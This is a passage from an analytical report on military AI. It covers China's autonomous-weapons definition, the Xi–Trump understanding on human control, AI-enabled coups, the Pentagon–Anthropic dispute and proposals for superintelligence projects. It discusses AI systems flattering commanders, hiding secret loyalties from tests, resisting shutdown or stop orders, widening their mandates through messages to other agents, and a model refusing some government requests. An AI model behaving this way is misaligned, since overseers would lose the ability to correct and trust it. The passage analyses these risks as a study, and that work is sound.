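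In 2026 the PLA Daily warned, according to SCMP, that AI systems trained on human feedback tend to flatter their users and could confirm a commander's prejudices by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives. Frightened officers also tell their superiors what they want to hear. The commission condemned "fabricated training results" in its disciplinary rules of late 2025, and Lim argues that such false reports would feed any AI that relies on them to judge readiness or supplies. An AI adviser could therefore give Xi the same false picture as his generals do, with more apparent authority. False reports would affect a system that works from radar or camera data far less. None of the roughly 57,000 articles in Lim's sample connects the pressure that purges put on officers to the quality of military data.

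### China's definition in Geneva

China has also proposed an international ban, though a very narrow one. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to the Geneva talks, would divide autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states would prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. It gives an unacceptable weapon five characteristics:

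- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

The proposed ban covers only weapons that meet all five conditions. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) criticizes this as a comfortable position that leaves out many of the weapons China is developing, including some that might fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers. For example, the ten Ukrainian quadcopters that reportedly flew under orders to destroy anything in an area, with no link to their operators, would meet the first four conditions, but nothing suggests that they learned during the flight, so the ban would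 not cover them. The Russian Molniya that looked for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia would be even more clearly outside the ban, because it had a defined type of target.

Chinese delegates do not regard their definition as narrow. *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes an article based on interviews with the delegates, who expect rapid technical progress to make weapons outside all human control possible soon. If they are right, a ban agreed before anyone has such weapons would be much easier to obtain than one that requires armies to give them up, as a 1995 ban on blinding lasers showed. But even then, the definition's last condition would be hard to apply, because inspectors would have to establish what people had expected of a weapon before it surprised them.

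The rules for acceptable weapons are stricter than the ban suggests. People must be able to suspend such a weapon "at any time", and the Molniya's owners could not do this after launch. The Molniya would therefore be neither acceptable nor banned, and the paper does not say what should happen to such weapons. Taken literally, the condition is also stricter than the American Directive 3000.09, which permits weapons that nobody can override. But China would let each country decide on its own measures, so the condition is not binding.

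The proposal comes close to describing an open-ended weapon that has escaped its owner's control. But it does not require a weapon's objective to have an end point, so an agent ordered to gain as much as possible would be acceptable as long as it obeyed the law and could be switched off. China still used the same definition in 2025. That November, it abstained when 156 states at the UN General Assembly voted for urgent work on a binding instrument. The United States and Russia voted against.

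### What Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen

Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two months after they agreed at a summit to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a further understanding about weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the same interview, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

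The broader version would cover every shot by a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, while the narrower one would allow a general to start an operation and leave all later decisions to machines, including open-ended agents. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. China's own account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). By contrast, when Biden and Xi discussed nuclear weapons in 2024, both governments published the same sentence.

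Even so, Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. Neither leader gave up much by agreeing to it, because both already say at home that they want humans in command. They have not offered each other a way to check compliance.

### Machines do not mutiny

A ruler who distrusts his officers might also distrust autonomous weapons, or he could see them as a replacement for the officers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power. Their summary of the paper points out that even dictators now depend on other people, because they need soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern. Those people can refuse, as General Xu Qinxian, commander of the PLA's 38th Group Army, did in May 1989 when he declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The party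 found other commanders, and a military court later sent Xu to prison. If enough generals had refused, the party leadership might have had to give way.

Machines with the right instructions would not refuse orders, since they have no relatives in the crowd, no patrons and no ambition to rule. A government could also test one copy of a program thousands of times and give the same program to every unit, which it cannot do with a general. Most important, such machines might end the trade-off that Talmadge describes between military strength and a ruler's personal security. A ruler who no longer feared a coup could unite his commands, train his forces realistically and let them act quickly, and a rival that still depended on people would have a reason to do the same. Nouwens considers it possible that PLA leaders will turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyal officers if high-level corruption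 persists, but Lim finds almost no support for such substitution in the PLA Daily.

But a machine's loyalty depends on whoever builds and updates it. Davidson and his co-authors warn that a developer could hide secret loyalties in a system so well that tests would not reveal them. The ruler would then have to watch his engineers as closely as he once watched his generals, though he probably understands engineers less well.

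Identical machines can also all fail the ruler at once. In a hypothetical coup that needs at least ten of twenty commanders, each has a 10% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that ten or more join is about 1 in 140,000. Real officers persuade one another, so the true chance is higher, but each approach to a colleague also risks betrayal. If the same program runs all twenty commands and has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a hidden loyalty, the ruler has a 1 in 100 chance of losing them all. He could buy different programs from rival developers, but that would divide his forces again and bring back some of the old coordination problems.

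Punishment, the other half of Feaver's theory, has no obvious equivalent for software. A general who disobeys risks his career, his family and his life. An agent may try to avoid shutdown, but threatening a disloyal one with shutdown could make it act sooner. A reader's comment on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it during the takeover and cannot easily use people to control it. A ruler who removed everyone who could disobey him would have no people left to help him against the machines.

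### Which machine a ruler would want

A ruler who still chose machines would want obedient ones, and obedience is difficult to combine with an open-ended goal. An obedient agent follows its owner's latest order, even if it reverses an earlier one, but an agent that counts only territory, as in the Korean example, has a reason to resist an order to stop. The conflict remains even if the goal is the ruler's own safety. An agent ordered to keep him in power as long as possible might try to stop him from retiring or compromising with his opponents, even if he wanted to.

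Fear of overthrow lowers the threshold in the earlier example, where an open-ended agent was worth having if its chance of failure was below 10%. If the ruler expects a failure to remove him from power, and so counts the harm from it as 1,000 instead of 200, the threshold falls to 2%. But losing a war can also bring down a ruler, as defeat in the Falklands in 1982 brought down Argentina's military government. A leader who expected that would put more value on the extra chance of victory, which would raise the threshold again. Xi's purges suggest that, at least in peacetime, he fears disloyalty more than a loss of fighting power.

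The strongest demand for an open-ended agent in such a state might come from internal security. Lim cites the analyst Rob Pierce, who argues that the Chinese system constantly generates new reasons to purge. An order to search officers' messages for any sign of disloyalty has no natural end, because there will always be more messages to search and weaker signs to look for. The agent would need no weapon and could not mutiny in the usual sense. But unless someone set a standard of proof and a stopping point, it could seriously harm its owner by reporting so many suspects that he had nobody competent left to command his army.

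## The Pentagon's push for speed in 2026 and its dispute with Anthropic

The American government publishes much of what it asks for from military AI, whereas outsiders have to infer what Chinese leaders want. In 2026 it issued two major policies on military AI and fought Anthropic, a supplier, in court over two uses of the company's language model. The court record includes private emails, so the evidence goes beyond what officials wrote for the public.

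### The January memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, so poor alignment is one cause of control failures. In terms of the earlier worked example, Hegseth was asserting that the expected harm pL is smaller than the gain from moving sooner, but he estimated neither. His argument supports fielding a bounded agent a few months early as much as it supports fielding an open-ended one.

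Several orders put this into practice. They call for the newest commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release, and they make suppliers' ability to meet that deadline a main criterion in buying. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, so testers would have to run ten a day. That is easy if software can run and mark the trials, but hard if each one needs soldiers and a realistic exercise.

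A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth's list of areas with possible "blockers" includes testing and certification. The board's power might extend to Directive 3000.09, which is department policy, not law, though the memorandum does not mention the directive. If so, the Senate committee's plan to write the directive's review process into law would stop the board from waiving it.

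Officials must also measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding will depend largely on the last two measures. These are open-ended goals for officials rather than for machines, but an official whose budget depends on them has little reason to ask for tighter limits on an agent.

One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The targeting tool that reporters described in June, which proposes options within seconds, is this general kind of agent. Hegseth did not say what objectives such agents should have or when they should stop, so the project could produce either bounded or open-ended agents.

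Finally, every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. This order led to the department's break with Anthropic.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

President Donald Trump set policy for all the national security agencies on 5 June, in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also known as Memorandum 11. He promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and accused competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. By the argument from competition, the United States should then have cared less about oversight too. Trump instead ordered agencies to make sure that all the AI they adopt has four properties:

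- **Reliability:** the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness:** it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including some that its designers did not intend.
- **Steerability:** people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- **Controllability:** people can monitor its operation and results, and take corrective action as needed.

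None of these requires an objective to have an end. An agent that obeyed an order to gain as much ground as possible would be perfectly steerable. Controllability is a stronger limit because, read strictly, it would exclude agents that nobody can reach after launch. The Army plans to use ECHOTRIBBLE's agents this way in isolated networks. But the definition does not require that correction be possible during a mission, so officials could argue that replacing a faulty model afterwards is enough.

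Trump's aim resembles the aim John Mearsheimer attributes to all great powers, since no advantage over "any and all adversaries" is clearly enough. Yet he asked for agents that obey, as one would expect given the principal-agent problem.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant exceptions for up to a year. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Agency official, summarizes the demand on suppliers as no "kill switches". Under these rules, only the government may switch a system off. In the same piece, Nguyen's Council colleague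 Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under President Joe Biden, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but doubts that people will trust this administration to carry out what it has written.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute, most of it uncontested, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in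 July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform that gives its staff access to AI models. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In other words, he thought p was too high for the current model, an objection that might no longer apply to better models. He objected to surveillance partly because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing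 laws did not anticipate. If so, a promise to obey the law would not prevent such surveillance, however well Claude worked.

The department's leaders replied that the law and the elected government should decide what the armed forces do. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Michael also worried that a commander under missile attack could not wait for a call to Anthropic. By his account, the company's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of its limits.

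Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

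The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began a day later. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." His email is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage its own model.

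### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin in California ruled for the company on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The law in her case covers secret sabotage by an adversary, and she held that it does not cover openly insisting on contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with the company.

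The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first said that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that once Anthropic had delivered a model, the company could not access it, change it, shut it down or see what the department asked it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery. Judge Lin answered that many suppliers could do that, and that the department and its contractors test each new version. She left the department free to buy its AI elsewhere.

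The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled under a different law, on the security of government purchasing, and reached the opposite result. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorized tasks. There had been a minor case of a model refusing government work in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although nobody suggested that Anthropic had intended this.

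At the hearing in May, Katsas had argued that the current model mattered little, since "AI three months from now will be totally different" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). His colleague Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both points apply to every supplier of large language models. Anthropic differed in that the department distrusted it, and the judges disagreed about whether its refusal of contract terms justified that distrust. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the grounds that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

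On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Judge Lin's ruling still blocks the wider measures.

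Anthropic insisted on limits and bore the cost of the dispute, which did not arise from a control failure. The company estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and other suppliers now know what a refusal might cost them.

### Fewer limits, or limits of its own?

The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that was true, removing the limits would have given it authority but no immediate military advantage. Hegseth publicly demanded access for every lawful purpose. Within hours of the break, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own deal with the department, which reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but its inclusion suggests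 that the department may have objected less to safeguards than to a supplier's right to refuse.

Yet a limit set by law alone is looser than the one Anthropic wanted. American law does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite Directive 3000.09, as Trump has ordered it to do. If the department had never expected to want the prohibited uses, it would have had less reason to break with a supplier whose product Hegseth had praised. The January memorandum shows that the department also wanted to remove some of its own requirements. The evidence best fits the view that the department insisted on setting its limits alone and wanted to be free to loosen them.

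How long a limit lasts depends partly on who sets it. Finland left the mine treaty as its fear of Russia grew, and a department can waive its own policy within a day. A department cannot waive a supplier's terms, so those might survive a crisis that led officials to drop their own rules. But voters cannot remove a company's executives, who might also loosen the terms to win a contract or tighten them in the middle of a war. Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits, which would make it hard for the department or the company to change them alone.

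The department's position also reflects a wish for control. A company that sells a model to a military has trained that model and can retrain it, so the military has to worry about the company's wishes as well as its own orders. A ruler who replaced his generals with machines would have to worry about his engineers in the same way.

### Wide permission and unlimited goals

The dispute was about what a customer is permitted to use a model for. This is separate from whether the model's task has an end, as these hypothetical orders show.

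| | Task with an end | Task without an end |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier prohibits some uses** | Translate these forty intercepted messages | Learn as much as possible about a rival's navy |
| **Supplier permits any lawful use** | Destroy this radar, then stop | Sink as many enemy warships as possible |

Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, so an officer could have given Claude the open-ended task in the top row without violating them. The "any lawful use" clause allows all four orders but does not favour the two in the right-hand column. The court's account of the negotiations does not suggest that either side proposed a rule about stopping conditions.

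Wide permission still matters because it lets officers give open-ended orders in more dangerous settings, including lethal ones. But a buyer may want it just to avoid asking the supplier to approve each new task, so the department's demand for it is only weak evidence that the department wants agents with unlimited goals.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new military command for uncrewed systems on 30 September. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is meant to combine buying and operating drones, so that soldiers and engineers can adapt them quickly. Hegseth said Ukraine showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", more than the need for any one type of drone.

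The department wants the command to begin work by 1 October 2027. A command of this kind needs legislation, but if Congress does not pass it, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems and deliver "persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange", which means destroying equipment worth more than the weapons used to destroy it.

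Despite the command's name, this mission is mostly about price, numbers and speed of adaptation. Remotely piloted drones could do much of it. The mission has no end point, like US Cyber Command's persistent engagement, but a command can pursue it through many bounded operations.

It would be dangerous to give an agent the measure of success as its objective. Suppose a $1,000 drone could destroy either a $5 million radar or a $2,000 motorboat packed with explosives and heading for a crowded harbour. An agent that considered only the target's cost relative to the drone's would choose the radar, at 5,000 to 1, and let the boat through.

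### Systems that choose their own missions

The clearest published call for machines that set their own tasks comes from an entrepreneur rather than a military officer. In *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, Goncharuk (2025) expects people to keep setting goals for the next few years, but urges the United States to aim for systems that "determine their own missions" within five years. An uncrewed submarine might notice an enemy ship and decide to shadow it, or a surveillance drone might decide to jam the enemy's radios when it sees a chance. Goncharuk heads a company that develops autonomous systems, so he would gain if armed forces took his advice.

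He argues from competition, warning that Russia and China are already building machines that need no data links "or even instructions". The wreckage from Zaporizhzhia supports the point about data links, but the drone there did have instructions, which specified a particular petrol station and a type of target. His other reasons are jamming, the shortage of drone pilots and the need to evacuate wounded soldiers when a radio link fails. All of these reasons support letting a machine finish a task without help, but none requires it to choose the task.

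Even the submarine does not have to be an open-ended agent. Its commander could limit it to one strait for two weeks and forbid it from firing, but still let it choose which ships to follow. It would become open-ended if its underlying purpose were to gain every advantage it could. Goncharuk does not call for that, and elsewhere in the article he describes future machines as interpreting a commander's intent.

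Writers with military experience generally want people to keep more of the decisions. Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, expect the first country that uses AI agents well to gain an "overwhelmingly decisive" advantage. Strohmeyer is a retired Air Force officer, and he and Tadross work for Scale AI, a commercial interest that the article discloses. All three want agents to prepare options at machine speed for people to choose from. But in the article's opening scene, a planning agent alerts the human staff and at the same time prompts other AI systems to start national-level countermeasures without anyone's approval. If armies connected their agents this way, the agents' mandates could widen through messages between programs without any official deciding to widen them.

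In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) proposes treating AI agents as subordinates. He draws on mission command, the American military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. Agents would follow their commander's intent even when out of contact, and the commander would remain responsible for every risk. Under American doctrine, that intent includes the desired end state, so agents could choose their methods but not decide what counts as finished.

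Nichols also wants commanders to test agents on the tasks the agents will do, because their abilities are so uneven. He cites results in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task. He prefers models that military units control themselves, which would remove the supplier's veto and any protection that a supplier's refusal might give.

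He has practised this at home, where he runs dozens of agents as a hobby. Their mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers do. He mentions no limit on how much they should buy, though his budget presumably sets one. Evidently, a commander who believes in clear intent can still give an open-ended order, and a military budget would be a much weaker limit than his own.

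## Proposals for a national project to build superhuman AI

The Defense Department mostly buys models that companies have already built. Since 2024, some people in Washington have wanted the government to go further by leading or funding a project to build AI that outperforms people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost any mental work at least as well as a person, while superintelligence would be far more capable.

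Governments run many programmes that never finish, such as disease control, and this doesn't make the programmes' tools dangerous. An open-ended AI project would be more worrying if its mandate became the goal of the AI it built.

### What the mandates ask for

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which he argued that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake (Aschenbrenner, 2024). In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence.

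He came closer than most to naming an end point. Once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States would offer it non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the technology. But this requires a lead large enough to make China give up, and he could not say how large that is. The United States would also have to keep its lead afterwards, or China would have less reason to honour the deal.

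Kannegieter (2024), writing for Lawfare, objected that if a decisive moment is near, states can justify nearly anything to reach it first. The objection shows how a deadline can weaken every other limit, though it doesn't refute the forecast. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by May 2026 most of the essay's technical forecasts that he examined had come true or were on course, while most of its political prescriptions had not been followed. The leading companies had not merged their efforts, and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars.

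In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also wanted funding on a scale that matched "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". That goal has no end point, unlike acquisition, because a country that has AGI can still lose its lead. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission gave little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI, judged that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If so, a crash programme might speed up AGI development in both countries.

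President Donald Trump invoked the Manhattan Project in November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission to speed up scientific research with AI. His order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), gives the Energy Department deadlines, such as 90 days to identify computing resources and 120 days to identify a first set of data and models. It sets no date for the overall aim of furthering America's "technological dominance and global strategic leadership". The order calls for AI agents that automate research, but not for superhuman AI.

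The Super Intelligence Force is a task force that builds nothing, though its name sounds the most like a project to build superintelligence. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, and *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026) quotes its purpose as ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The name comes from an order Trump signed in September 2026. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order told agencies to use the term for AI in general and gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that the meaning was still unclear.

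The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to advise on how the government should handle AI (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It commissioned a report on risks, including "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is to build a system for AI companies to report incidents to the government, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Members did not discuss new rules at the first meeting. The chairman, Jay Clayton, wants to prevent overregulation, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports.

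| Mandate | Operative words | What would finish it |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | "decisive economic and military advantage" | A deal with China, after gaining a lead of unstated size |
| Commission's programme | "racing to and acquiring" AGI | Having AGI, though "leadership" would go on |
| Genesis Mission | "technological dominance and global strategic leadership" | Nothing, though single tasks have deadlines |
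| Super Intelligence Force | "continues to lead the World" | Nothing, though its first assignment lasts 120 days |

Most of these aims are comparative, like the lasting advantage that Trump sought in Memorandum 11. A state can always lose a lead, so the work never ends. But leading is a weaker aim than gaining as much as possible, because a government that had decided how large a lead it needed could slow down once it had one. None of these mandates specifies how large that lead should be.

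### The Manhattan Project after Germany

The original Manhattan Project began with the refugee physicist Leo Szilard's fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt of the danger. Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war, later wrote that the policy was to "spare no effort in securing the earliest possible successful development of an atomic weapon". A working bomb would complete that task, but Stimson's wording includes no instruction to stop if Germany dropped out of the race.

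In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not close to building one. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, recalled telling an officer that the United States would now not have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

By then the project had other purposes. In May 1943 the committee that oversaw it had discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. The war with Japan was still killing thousands of people a week, which was a serious reason to continue. Other reasons were less noble. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior official, warned Roosevelt that the project's cost was approaching $2 billion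 and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if it failed.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after he learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. He is the only scientist known to have quit for that reason. Forty years later he wrote that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had remarked at dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Security officers suspected Rotblat of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Robert Wilson, who stayed, later regretted that he had not reconsidered when Germany surrendered. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago petitioned against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused published surrender terms. Most of the project's more than 100,000 workers did not know what they were making, so they could not tell that its original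 purpose no longer applied.

Many scientists left Los Alamos after Japan surrendered, including its director, Robert Oppenheimer, but the work continued with the Soviet Union as the new rival. Talks on international control failed in 1946, and the American stockpile grew from a handful of bombs to more than 31,000 in 1967. Nobody had to give the programme an open-ended mandate at the start, because each time one purpose ended, another was ready. The people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who were the first to be harmed, had no say in the programme.

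### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient to enable the project or state holding it "to achieve complete world domination". Aschenbrenner illustrated a milder version with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 or 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own.

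A modest lead could become decisive if AI takes over AI research. Suppose two countries' AI doubles in capability every year and one country is six months ahead, so its AI is about 1.4 times as capable. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month in both countries, the same six-month lead would make its AI 64 times as capable, and the country would lose that whole advantage if it paused for six months for safety.

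A prize this large changes the earlier worked example, where an open-ended agent was the better choice if the expected harm from failure, pL, was below 20. If the prize is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 200. If the harm from a failure stayed at 200, a state would then accept any failure rate below 100%. But losing control of a superintelligence would harm its owner far more than losing control of a drone, and people who stress only the size of the prize leave this out. If the harm were 10,000, the state should accept only a failure rate below 2%.

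In principle, a decisive advantage is also enough, because a state that can already impose its will gains little from more power. In practice, the aim becomes open-ended because nobody can be sure an advantage is decisive without testing it, and a state that wants to keep it must indefinitely prevent others from catching up.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949 is a reason for doubt, since it did not keep the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948 or building its own bomb. The United States had only about 13 bombs in 1947, so the monopoly was less powerful than it looked. A superintelligent planner would still need factories, time for tests and a way to find submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Bostrom drew another lesson from the monopoly, which is that people may decline to gamble for domination because they value additional power less as they gain more and dislike large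 risks, but an AI need not share either trait. His argument gives a state a reason not to give an AI an open-ended goal, even if the state itself has one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rejected a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that rivals would not wait for it to succeed. A state that built superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it kept control of it, and everyone might die if it did not. Other states would have reason to stop the project in either case.

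*Superintelligence Strategy* argued that the AI powers were already in a standoff, which it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. A threatened state would start with spying and covert sabotage of a rival's training runs. It could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to bombing the data centres. The paper recommended that governments make these stages of escalation clear in advance, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and develop ways to inspect one another's projects.

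Critics questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), pointed out that a missile launch is unmistakable and sensors can detect it, while a bid for superintelligence has no agreed starting point and takes place inside computers. Nuclear retaliation would also destroy a country, whereas sabotage may only delay its project. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that rivals would have to act before AI began to improve itself quickly, because they might not have time afterwards. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that threats of preventive attack would produce stability.

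Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information or exact red lines, since uncertainty about what a rival will tolerate also makes states careful. Large projects need huge numbers of chips and many employees, which makes them hard to hide from spies. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at AI that conducts AI research by itself, well before superintelligence exists.

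Whether they are right depends largely on how often rivals would notice and act in time. Suppose a successful bid is worth 100 to a state and a sabotaged one is worth −50. If rivals stop a share d of all bids, a bid is worth 100 × (1 − d) − 50 × d on average, which is positive until d reaches two-thirds. Rivals who stopped only one bid in three would therefore not deter a state with these payoffs. Uncertainty about d would strengthen deterrence only if governments overestimated it.

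The Stuxnet worm is evidence both for and against sabotage as a deterrent. It reached an isolated Iranian plant, but Iran kept enriching uranium. An AI project might recover even faster, because a saved copy of a model can replace a destroyed one. If sabotage fails to deter a project, it could also lead those running it to work faster and more secretly, as usually happens in a security dilemma.

The threat of attack could still make a bounded project more attractive than an open-ended one, because a rival has less reason to attack a programme with a stated limit that inspectors can check. A programme meant to secure permanent dominance threatens rivals even if its AI obeys every order.

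### The dialogue with China

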